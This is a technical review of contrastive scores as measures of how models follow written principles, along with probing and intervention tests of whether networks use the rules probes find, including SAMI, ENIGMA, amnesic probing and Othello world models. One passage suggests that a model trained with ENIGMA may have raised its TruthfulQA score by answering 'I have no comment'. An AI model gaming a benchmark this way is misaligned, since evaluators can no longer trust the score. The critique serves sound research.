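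In van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments, the choice of alternatives affected how well a linear probe could identify speech sounds from networks trained on recordings of many speakers. The probe's accuracy was 57.3% when the alternatives included other speakers but nothing from the current recording, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings of the same speaker. Presumably, the network could rule out other speakers by voice alone, without learning as much about the sounds.

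The same thing can happen with rules. Suppose one model writes a random balanced string of eight brackets when told to balance them. A second model ignores order and writes any string of eight with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The alternative rules are "use more opening brackets" and "use more closing brackets", and both models follow these perfectly. Neither model writes a string with equal numbers when given an alternative rule, so both get the full 1.10 nats.

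If we replace one alternative with "use equal numbers in the wrong order", the first model follows this rule too and still gets 1.10 nats. The second model treats it the same as the balance rule, so its strings are equally likely after either rule, and its score falls to 0.41 nats.

### When does the score measure information?

Under certain conditions, the average score is a lower bound on the mutual information between texts and principles, which measures how much knowing a text reduces uncertainty about which principle it goes with. Van den Oord and colleagues derived this bound using an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues gave the first exact proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019).

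The proof assumes that the alternatives come from the same distribution as the true principles. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the same condition, which is that researchers must draw the alternatives independently of the text. The scoring function doesn't have to be accurate, since a poor one only makes the bound looser.

The denominator must also include the true principle. Poole and colleagues show that using the true probabilities and averaging over only the alternatives gives an upper bound on the information instead of a lower bound. This requirement is easy to overlook because some researchers leave out the true partner when they train networks. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) does so because earlier studies found that it improved performance.

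The bound cannot exceed log(K + 1), so it is loose whenever the true information is greater than that. Other estimators have a similar problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that with N samples, no lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution can exceed the order of ln N. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the amount of information a researcher wants to demonstrate.

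In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information. Their modified version estimates mutual information more accurately, but networks trained with it don't do better on later tasks. A lower bound can still show that some information is present, but it can't rank two models, because the model with the smaller bound may have more information.

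The score is no longer even a lower bound on mutual information if researchers write the alternatives themselves. Suppose a model's training principles are all about brackets, and it writes a random balanced string whichever one it reads. The mutual information between principle and string is then zero, because the string doesn't depend on the principle. But if the researcher uses "write a poem" and "list some fruit" as the alternatives, the model scores 1.10 nats.

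Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, train models to zoom in on the relevant part of an image. One reward compares how likely the model's next words are after the region it chose and after a nearby region that the researchers chose. With one alternative, the ceiling is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Helm and Gurevych explain that sampling the alternatives independently would make this a bound on mutual information, but would also encourage the model to zoom in on many different regions. They accept losing the bound and construct the alternatives themselves so that they can control the difficulty.

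Even a valid bound measures only whether texts vary with the principle, not whether they obey it. For example, a model could write `((((((((` whenever it is told to balance the brackets and `))))))))` whenever it is told not to. A reader could always tell from the string which instruction the model was given, even though the model never balanced the brackets.

### When an alternative fits as well as the true principle

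Suppose m of the K alternatives fit the text exactly as well as the true principle does. The denominator is then at least (m + 1) × exp(s₀), so the true principle's share is at most 1/(m + 1). The ceiling falls to

log(K + 1) − log(m + 1).

If one of two alternatives fits as well as the written principle, the score's ceiling falls from 1.10 to 0.41 nats. If both do, it falls to zero. With 99 alternatives, one that fits equally well lowers the ceiling only from 4.61 to 3.91 nats.

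A leaky negative has this effect even if the model understands the principle perfectly. If one alternative is "give every opening bracket a later partner and leave none over", which restates the balance rule, the model that writes only balanced strings gets 0.41 nats. The model that ignored order got the same score against a good alternative, so this score can't reveal a leak any better than a probe score in bits can.

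If each of two alternatives has a 20% chance of leaking, the average ceiling is 0.83 nats. Adding alternatives raises the ceiling, but the number of leaks grows too, so at this leak rate the ceiling approaches a limit of log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats.

Researchers who train networks this way call such alternatives false negatives. In image training, the alternatives are usually other images from the same dataset, so a picture of a dog may have another dog among its negatives. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, with K equally common classes, each negative has about a one in K chance of belonging to the same class as the original image, so the problem is minor only if there are many classes.

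*Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020) compares the usual loss with an ideal one that draws negatives only from other classes. In the limit of many negatives, the usual loss is an upper bound on the ideal one. The gap widens as the ideal loss gets smaller, so false negatives distort the loss most for networks that separate the classes best.

The proposed correction uses the same algebra as corrections for leaky probe labels. If a share ρ of randomly drawn items belong to the same class as the positive, the distribution of true negatives is

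(distribution of all items − ρ × distribution of positives) / (1 − ρ).

The method treats ρ as a constant that researchers choose in advance. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) lets it vary between items, since some classes are more common than others. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020), combining negatives that resemble the positive with a correction for false negatives gave the highest accuracy on STL10, an image dataset. Either method alone was less effective.

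These corrections help a network learn classes, but they conflict with the conditions for measuring information. If several principles in the distribution mean the same thing, no one can tell from a text which of them the model read. The lower score is then correct, and removing the equivalent alternatives would make it too high.

### Training a model to tell its principles apart

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, used a contrastive score to train language models to follow principles, without any human ratings of answers. Their method, SAMI, has four steps:

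1. A language model writes principles and their opposites, and the researchers combine these into different sets of instructions, called constitutions.
2. The model in training answers the same question under each constitution.
3. The researchers calculate how likely each answer is under each constitution.
4. They adjust the model so that each answer fits its own constitution best, and each constitution fits its own answer best.

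The comparison between constitutions for a given answer uses the form that Poole and colleagues proved to be a lower bound. The comparison between answers for a given constitution needs the extra assumption that all the answers are equally likely when averaged over constitutions. That assumption seems unlikely to hold, since short, ordinary answers are usually more probable than long ones.

The score rose during training, as Fränken and colleagues expected, because the training was designed to raise it. Better evidence comes from GPT-4, which judged which of two answers followed the principles better. After three rounds of training, GPT-4 chose the trained Mistral-7B's answers over the original model's in 66% of comparisons on requests for help and 77% on potentially harmful requests, after correcting for answer length.

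Fränken and colleagues also trained Llama-3-70B on fifteen principles for writing summaries, such as "talk like a pirate", and tested it on five others. When the model reasoned before it answered, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the original model's in 68% of comparisons for the training principles and 67% for the new ones. The model evidently learned something about following written principles in general, not only how to follow the fifteen it was trained on.

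The method's limits are consistent with the difference between identifying a principle and obeying it. Training for too long can make the model produce gibberish, and Fränken and colleagues say the principles must already have at least a weak connection to the right behaviour. Without that connection, training could strengthen any difference between the answers.

### A broadcaster's principles and two sets of negatives

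In *ENIGMA* (2025), Seneque, Ho and colleagues extended SAMI at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) to measure whether a model's reasoning reflects the ABC's editorial policies, and to predict before training which principles would work well. Their nine positive principles include exercising editorial control, presenting facts accurately and not misrepresenting any perspective.

A language model wrote nine negative principles to go with the positive ones. One was "Yield editorial control to outside interests." These negatives performed poorly, which Seneque and colleagues attributed to the negatives simply negating the positives and sharing many words with them. For a second set, they asked for principles that described procedures instead of negating the positives and that shared little wording with them. One of these was "Let sponsors or partners pre-approve copy changes that affect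 how they are portrayed."

They tested both sets on two Google models that they had not yet trained, Gemma-3-1B-IT (one billion parameters) and Gemma-3-4B-IT (four billion). They took 1,000 questions with ready-made reasoning from the CoT-Collection, a public dataset, and measured how much better the model predicted the reasoning when a principle was inserted into the prompt. The AUC shows how well this gain separates the positive principles from the negative ones.

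| Measure | 1B, original negatives | 1B, rewritten negatives | 4B, original negatives | 4B, rewritten negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in predictability from positives (bits per token) | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.0575 | 0.0575 |
| Contrastive bound for positives (bits) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Contrastive bound for negatives (bits) | 0.62 | 0.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Margin for positives | 6.39 | 6.39 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
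| Margin for negatives | 3.97 | −0.045 | 4.42 | −0.022 |
| "Effective" information | 2.42 | 6.44 | 2.06 | 6.50 |
| AUC | 0.074 | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.356 |
| Sufficiency Index | 0.715 | 1.959 | 0.582 | 1.956 |

The effective information is the margin for positives minus the margin for negatives. For the smaller model, it rose from 6.39 − 3.97 = 2.42 to 6.39 + 0.045 = 6.44. The figures for the positive principles stayed the same because neither those principles nor the model had changed.

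The Sufficiency Index is meant to measure how suitable a set of principles is for training. The published values equal 0.6 times the gain in predictability, plus 0.3 times the effective information, plus 0.1 times (2 × AUC − 1). For the smaller model, the index rose by 1.24, of which 1.20 came from the effective information. Meaningless text might well have a margin of zero and an AUC of 0.5, and negatives with those values would have raised the index to 1.99, slightly above the rewritten set's score.

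### What the rewritten negatives changed

Seneque and colleagues have a reasonable argument for the rewrite. If a positive and a negative share most of their words, a model may respond to both similarly, and the comparison will then understate the positive principle's contribution. They also combined several measures to avoid relying on any one, and implemented a detector for leaky negatives.

But shared wording also makes a negative well matched. One of the original negatives repeats a positive principle exactly, except that "clear bias" replaces "due impartiality". For the smaller model, the original negatives' margin was 62% of the positives' margin, so most of the positive margin didn't depend on whether the principle prescribed good or bad journalism. With the rewritten negatives, that part is no longer subtracted, so it counts as effective information.

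The two sets also differ in topic, style and length. The original negatives are mostly about independence, accuracy and bias in general terms, while the rewritten ones mention sources, quotes and datasets. The positives average about eleven words, the original negatives eight and the rewritten ones thirteen. Any of these differences could have lowered the margin for the negatives.

It is also unclear whether the original negatives were leaky. For example, an instruction to yield editorial control plainly doesn't satisfy a principle about keeping it. Seneque and colleagues inferred leaks from the scores, which is as risky as letting a probe filter its own test set.

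The AUC is less favorable than the effective information. Nine positives and nine negatives make 81 pairs. The smaller model's AUC was 0.074 before the rewrite and 0.272 after it, which means that the positive principle made the reasoning easier to predict than the negative one did in 6 pairs before and 22 after. The negative principle still helped more in most pairs after the rewrite. If the two sets were equally helpful, chance would produce an AUC at least as far from 0.5 as 0.272 about 11% of the time, so the rewritten negatives may be as helpful as the positives.

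Seneque and colleagues suggest that a negative principle may still make correct reasoning more likely, because the text contains the correct answer. Alternatively, the principles may be mostly irrelevant, since the dataset covers mathematics and many other tasks, and a rule about sponsors has no bearing on how to solve an equation. Adding any short instruction to the prompt might change the probabilities by a similar amount.

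The contrastive score of 1.40 bits also can't be a valid lower bound on the mutual information if the researchers didn't choose the principles to suit the texts. The reasoning already existed when they inserted the ABC's principles next to it, so the principles had no influence on it. A text then carries no information about which principle is next to it, and the true mutual information is zero.

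The effective information also cannot be mutual information in the usual sense. A choice among nine equally likely principles has only log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of uncertainty, so no text could provide 6.44 bits of information about it, let alone 6.44 nats.

### What happened after training

Seneque and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the Sufficiency Index seemed to predict the results of training. They rewarded the smaller model for putting its reasoning and answer inside prescribed tags, regardless of the content. They gave a smaller reward to texts that fit their own principle better than two alternatives, and used a loss based on SAMI to match texts to prompts and prompts to texts. Another term limited how far the model's activations moved from the original model's.

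The table compares the two ENIGMA runs with runs that used only the format reward and runs that used the format reward plus random noise. GPQA contains very difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods. The row score measures how well a text identifies its principle among three, and the column score measures how well a principle identifies its text. Both scores are in nats.

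| Run | GPQA | TruthfulQA | Row score | Column score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.136 | 0.381 | – | – |
| Format reward | 0.141 | 0.361 | −0.019 | −0.133 |
| Format reward and noise | 0.183 | 0.339 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| ENIGMA, original negatives | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.102 | 0.000 |
| ENIGMA, rewritten negatives | 0.205 | 0.502 | 0.094 | −0.046 |

On TruthfulQA, the run with the rewritten negatives scored 0.50 and the run with the original ones scored 0.24, a large difference in the direction the index predicted. On GPQA, the run with the original negatives scored higher. The contrastive scores don't explain the gain in truthfulness, because the run with the original negatives had the higher row and column scores.

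Seneque and colleagues suggest that the run with the original negatives learned surface features ("style over substance") and that a large gap between the row and column scores is a sign of this. But in their table, the gap is smaller for that run (0.102 nats) than for the run with the rewritten negatives (0.140 nats).

The metric may also have rewarded evasion, because TruthfulQA accepts "I have no comment" as a correct answer. The model trained with the rewritten negatives gave this answer to a question about eating watermelon seeds. Without reasoning first, it said that eating them was generally harmless, which is a better sign of truthfulness. Counting the refusals would show how much of the increase from 0.38 to 0.50 came from declining to answer.

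ENIGMA divides each text's log-probability by its length, which shrinks the differences between principles, so the small row scores don't necessarily mean that the texts reveal little about their principles. If every text's log-probability were 0.145 nats per token higher under its true principle than under either alternative, the row score would be 0.094. Over 100 tokens, the same difference would make the text almost two million times as likely under its true principle.

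Seneque and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the row score is a valid bound only if the alternatives follow the true distribution of principles for each question. Because they sample alternatives uniformly, they treat the score as a diagnostic and "not a calibrated MI estimate". In the main text, however, they describe the scores as valid lower bounds that show that the model's texts encode the principles. If the training principles were also chosen uniformly at random, the sampling would not invalidate the bound. But the scores exclude texts with the wrong format or high uncertainty, which could still bias them.

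### Did the negatives take part in training?

The two runs were supposed to differ only in their constitutions, but the published sets contain the same nine positive principles. Each training prompt includes one of these principles. The alternatives for the row score and the reward come from the same pool, and the SAMI-based loss compares prompts that all contain positive principles. As described, the negative principles have no role in training.

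Seneque and colleagues say elsewhere that contrastive training moves texts away from negatives, so their code may have used the negative principles in a way the detailed description omits. If it did, the comparison between the runs depends on an unknown step. If it didn't, both runs had the same training setup, and the difference of 0.26 on TruthfulQA came from random variation between runs or an unreported change.

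The paper reports one result for each condition and notes that results varied with the random seed, without giving the size of the variation. If two identical setups can score 0.24 and 0.50, a single run can't show that ENIGMA improved on the original model's 0.38 either. Several runs with each set would show whether the difference is repeatable, and the training code would show whether the negatives could have caused it.

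### Which controls are missing?

The most useful missing control would separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. The original negatives and nearly all the published positives use general wording, but the rewritten negatives describe procedures. The table gives the margins for the smaller model.

| | General wording | Procedural wording |
|---|---|---|
| Good journalism | 6.39 | missing |
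| Bad journalism | 3.97 | −0.045 |

The missing cell needs principles such as "call a primary source to confirm each claim before you publish". If their margin is close to 6, the score depends on whether a principle prescribes good journalism. If it is close to zero, the rewrite worked by changing the style.

Irrelevant principles of the same length, such as ones about storing wine or pruning roses, would show how any instruction affects the score, as would the positive principles with their words shuffled. If either control has a margin near zero, the rewritten negatives' margin of −0.045 isn't evidence that the model recognises them as bad journalism. If either has a margin near 6, the score for the positives doesn't reflect their meaning.

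These controls still wouldn't show that the model applies a principle to the right texts. For this, researchers need texts on which the principles actually bear, such as one news report that checks its facts but gives only one side, and another that gives both sides but checks nothing. They can score both reports under a principle about accuracy and under one about impartiality. If s is the log-probability of the report, the relevant quantity is

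[s(accuracy, checked report) − s(impartiality, checked report)] − [s(accuracy, two-sided report) − s(impartiality, two-sided report)].

This is the crossed design that Ben-Ami and colleagues used for questions and videos. It keeps the score from rising just because a principle makes every text more likely or because a report is easy to predict. Researchers would have to repeat the test with many reports and topics, and keep words such as "accurate" out of the reports so that shared vocabulary can't serve as a cue.

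## Does the model use the rule that the probe finds?

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the rule, even if the negatives are well matched and the score is clearly higher than on random networks. Suppose a network's activations contain two signals about a string of brackets, one for whether it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and one for whether it is balanced, and the network accepts the string if the first signal is on. A probe for balance will score 100% on any correctly labelled examples, yet the network will accept `())(()()`, which has four brackets of each kind but isn't balanced.

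Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether four image classifiers use the information that probes find. They sorted the units in each layer into 16 groups, trained a probe on each group to recognise a class of image, then switched the group off to see how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking. Units that responded much less to the class than to other images were among the best for probes, but switching them off did not affect how well the network identified the class. Switching off units had the largest effect when they responded selectively to the class and were also very active in general.

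Researchers can test more directly whether the model uses the rule by intervening on the activations and watching the output, or by choosing inputs or new tasks that separate the rule from its cues.

### Removing a property from the activations

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. If it does, removing the information should make its predictions worse.

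They removed it by training a linear probe for the property, deleting the directions it used, and training a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. Each deletion subtracted the activation's component along a direction, the same calculation Li and Kim used to adjust their grammaticality probes.

Deleting hundreds of directions could damage any prediction, whatever those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a negative control. The table gives results for BERT's final layer, in percent except for the number of directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because in this version of the test the input included the word it had to predict.

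| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
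| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The 12-tag result is good evidence that BERT uses the tag information, since it lost only about 4 points after the random deletion and 32 after the targeted one. Probes could also read phrase boundaries well, but deleting them did no harm. BERT may have finished using them by the final layer. When the researchers hid the words from BERT and deleted phrase boundaries at earlier layers, the deletions in the middle of the network had the largest effects.

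Elazar and colleagues are less convincing when they also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words. The deletion removed nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, and the random deletion did almost as much damage. With the words hidden, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% after either deletion. By the researchers' own criterion, this is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

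A second control tested whether the deletion removed more than the property. The researchers gave BERT the correct label for each word and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations must have removed other useful information too.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by deleting the property. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, because a rank correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant. But the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property at that layer.

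### Why deleting one direction is not enough

A network may need a property even if deleting the single direction that a probe found hardly changes the output. Jiang shows why, using activations that store the same value twice. Many researchers delete only that one direction and, if the output hardly changes, conclude that the network doesn't need the property.

Suppose a network's hidden state is h = (y, y), where y encodes whether a string is balanced, and a probe reads the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, y). The network's accuracy falls sharply if its output depends on the first number and stays the same if its output depends on the second. In both cases, a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second number, so neither result shows what the network would do without access to y.

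The remedy is to train a new probe after the deletion. Jiang did this for small networks with three tasks:

- *Parity:* say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- *Permutations:* track the order of three objects as they change places.
- *Brackets:* give the nesting depth at each point in a string with two types of bracket.

After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 trained networks. On brackets, the new probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer's first layer, even though the deletion made the network lose close to a third of its task accuracy. The information was still there, so the loss came from disturbing one copy of it.

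Jiang then used Elazar and colleagues' method of repeated deletion, deleting at most 100 of the 128 directions. The table gives the percentage of above-chance task accuracy that the networks lost, averaged over four training runs. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, updates a running state as it reads.

| Task and network | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | Full deletion | Random deletion of equal size |
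|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 51.6 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| Parity, Mamba | 36.8 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Permutations, transformer | 49.1 | 0.4 | 96.8 | 3.9 |
| Permutations, Mamba | 42.7 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 1.0 |
| Brackets, transformer | 82.9 | 3.8 | 93.2 | 58.6 |
| Brackets, Mamba | 56.4 | 3.2 | 69.9 | 30.7 |

For parity and permutations, Jiang reports that deleting one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, so the fuller deletion reverses the conclusion that the networks don't need the information. (An appendix gives drops of 19% and 32% for what seems to be the same one-direction test on parity, so the difference between the two deletions may be smaller.) For brackets, the fair comparison is at 32 directions, because deleting 100 random directions already does a lot of damage.

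The parity and permutation results are less surprising than they look, because these networks had to output the property that Jiang deleted, and Jiang deleted it at the last of their four layers. After that, the networks do little except normalise the activations and take weighted sums to produce the answer. If no linear probe can recover the answer from the activations, the output step will usually fail too. The bracket result for the transformer is more informative because three more layers follow the deletion.

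One Mamba network still solved parity perfectly after a deletion that left a newly trained probe with 51.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, which repeated deletion with linear probes can't remove. Later layers may also recover information deleted at an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, later layers recovered most of it.

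The layer where a probe is most accurate can differ from the layer where an intervention has the most effect. Jiang also fine-tuned a larger Mamba model to report nesting depth. The probe was most accurate at the last of the model's 24 layers (99.0%), but deleting the probe's direction there removed only 0.7% of the model's above-chance accuracy. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier removed 46%.

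### Changing the board inside an Othello network

Deleting information from a network tests whether the network needs it. Changing the information to a different value allows a more specific prediction, because if the network uses the rule, its output should change as the rule requires.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random games of the board game Othello. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or rules, and learned to predict a next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

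Nonlinear probes identified the state of each square (black, white or empty) with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a random network. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one square differently. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

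The model's predictions for the original board averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. With the change, the average fell to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 tests, where the altered boards could never occur in a legal game, the change reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found a much simpler way to make the change. Linear probes had reached only about 75% accuracy at telling black from white, but they reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations changed a disc's colour, with an average of 0.10 errors afterwards. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

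These results are strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves, but it may not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, all the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the whole board could. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Changing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network may combine several methods.

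### What a failed steering test can show

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report the opposite result for a question from behavioural economics. In some experiments, people take more risk after an open loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett tested whether the language model Gemma 3 4B represents this difference and uses it when placing bets.

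The difference-of-means direction came from 756 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described an open outcome and the other a settled one. On new pairs of the same kind, the settled prompt scored higher on this direction 91% of the time. On the prompts that asked for a bet or an investment, the settled prompt scored higher 81% of the time.

They then added multiples of this direction to the activations while the model answered. If the model used this direction to decide how much to bet, moving the activations towards "settled" and towards "open" should have had opposite effects. Instead, the average bet rose by 7 francs when they moved the activations one way and by 12 francs when they moved them the other way at the same strength. Bets could range from 1 to 1,000 francs. The median change was zero at every strength.

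Walsh and Barkett suggest that the direction tracks the meaning of the prompt but isn't connected to the model's choice of numbers. They argue that if the push had only been too weak, pushing in opposite directions would still have produced opposite effects. But if a push is weak enough, the measured effects are only noise, which need not reverse when the push does.

Their positive control suggests that the steering may have been weak. They asked the model directly whether each outcome was open or settled. If the direction affects any of the model's answers, it should affect these. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12%. Even without steering, the model was close to guessing, with 52% accuracy, and some prompts contained the instructions twice by mistake. Because steering barely changed how the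 model described the property, the test can't show much about whether the model uses the property for something else.

The intervention was also narrow, because Walsh and Barkett changed only one layer, and only at the last token. In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues expected a change at one layer to fail because later layers take in unaltered information from earlier moves, so they repeated the change at every layer from a chosen one onwards. In one of their examples, the next layer partly undid the first change. If they had changed only one layer, they might have reported a null result even though the network does use the board state.

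The Othello test had another advantage: legal moves must depend on the board, whereas Gemma's bets may not depend on whether an outcome is settled. Within matched pairs, differences along the direction were almost uncorrelated with differences in bets (r = 0.07) or in risk preference (r = 0.00). This is some evidence that Gemma doesn't use the direction, though ruling that use out would require testing other layers and tokens.

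Walsh and Barkett limit their null result to one model, one layer and one method. It shows that being able to read a property from a direction doesn't guarantee being able to control behaviour with that direction, but the model may still use the property.

### Can an intervention create the effect it reports?

Successful interventions face a different objection, which is that changing activations may produce values that never occur on real inputs, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an intervention can change the output as if a feature had changed, while acting through a normally dormant pathway.

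For example, let h = (a, b), where a is +1 for balanced strings and −1 for unbalanced ones, and b is 0 for every real string. The network's output depends only on b, so it never uses balance. Because b doesn't vary, the training data don't constrain the probe's weight on it, and the probe might learn the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The probe's score is then a/√2, which separates the classes perfectly.

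Adding 2v to the activations raises b from 0 to 1.41 and changes the output, so steering appears to work. Deleting v turns (a, 0) into (a/2, −a/2). The output now depends on balance, but only because the intervention copied balance into b.

Comparing the probe's direction with random directions may not reveal the problem. If the activations had 1,000 numbers instead of two, a random direction of length 1 would typically have a component of only about 0.03 along b, compared with 0.71 for v. The random directions would have almost no effect, so the probe's direction would seem special.

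Several other controls can help:

- *Match the variance.* Some directions vary much more than others on real inputs, so deleting them changes the activations more. Jiang compared single probe directions with random ones of similar variance, which cost at most 0.4% of above-chance accuracy. For deletions of many directions, Jiang matched only their number.
- *Predict the exact change.* Damaged activations might easily make a network worse at Othello, but they are unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves for a chosen board, 1,000 times over. This is the best reply to the objection in the Othello case. It is especially persuasive for the impossible boards, where the network can't have memorised the answers.
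- *Swap in real activations.* Researchers can replace an activation with one from another input, so that the new vector is at least one the network really produces. In a fine-tuned Mamba model, Jiang swapped the activation for one token at the second-last layer between inputs with different answers. This moved the output about 97% of the way to the other input's answer for parity and 98% for brackets.

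Swapping transfers everything in the activation, including any cues, so Jiang's result shows that the activation contains enough to determine the answer, but not that the probe's direction does. The rest of the input stays the same, so swapping may still produce a combination that never occurs naturally.

### Choosing inputs on which the rule and its cues disagree

Behavioural tests avoid this objection because they do not change the activations. Researchers can also use the matched negatives from probe experiments in these tests, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues did to distinguish networks that count from networks that follow the balance rule.

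Each suspected cue, such as the second bracket, needs its own test. Testing all 256 strings of eight brackets would settle what the network does with strings of that length, but not with longer ones.

The same approach works for Othello, where different boards can have the same legal moves. A network trained to predict moves might represent the full board, or only enough information to work out which moves are legal. Its ordinary predictions could be the same in either case, so researchers have to give it a new task.

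### Which rule does the model extend to a new task?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned models on small amounts of data to see how they would extrapolate. A similar test for brackets could use the number of brackets still open. A researcher would assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each possible number, fine-tune the network on a few labelled strings, and test it on others. If the network relies on this number, it should give `(()` and `()(` the same label, because each has one bracket open. Over many random labellings, it should often give `(((` a different label, because that string has three open.

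Vafa and colleagues measure these two tendencies separately. One score is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and the other is high if inputs in different states get different predictions. Both are needed because a model that makes the same prediction for every input would get a perfect score on the first.

The study tested five types of network on Othello and on a simpler task, in which an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions. The controls were networks with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same data. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the random start and the second is for the network already trained to predict moves. A perfect score is 1.

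| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 |

On the line task, training helped the LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) and Mamba on both measures. On Othello, training made every type of network worse at distinguishing boards. The transformer's score for identical boards didn't improve either, so training gave it no advantage on these tasks over random weights.

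The networks did seem to extend a different rule. They were more likely to give two boards the same prediction if the boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. The search instead found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. For a comparison model with direct access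 to the masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

The Othello results and the earlier interventions need not conflict, because they test different things. A network can use information about the board to choose legal moves without using it as the starting point for a new task. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and with little data it may favour whatever is easiest to adjust, even if the network represents the board. The results are therefore also compatible with Yuan and Søgaard (2025), who concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven different language models learn the board's layout.

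The networks may also have differed in how well they played the game. Vafa and colleagues report in one passage that about 90% of their network's top predictions were legal moves, and in another that close to 100% were. The figure for Li and colleagues' network was 99.99%. Running both tests on the same network would show whether its internal board can control its moves without guiding what it learns next.
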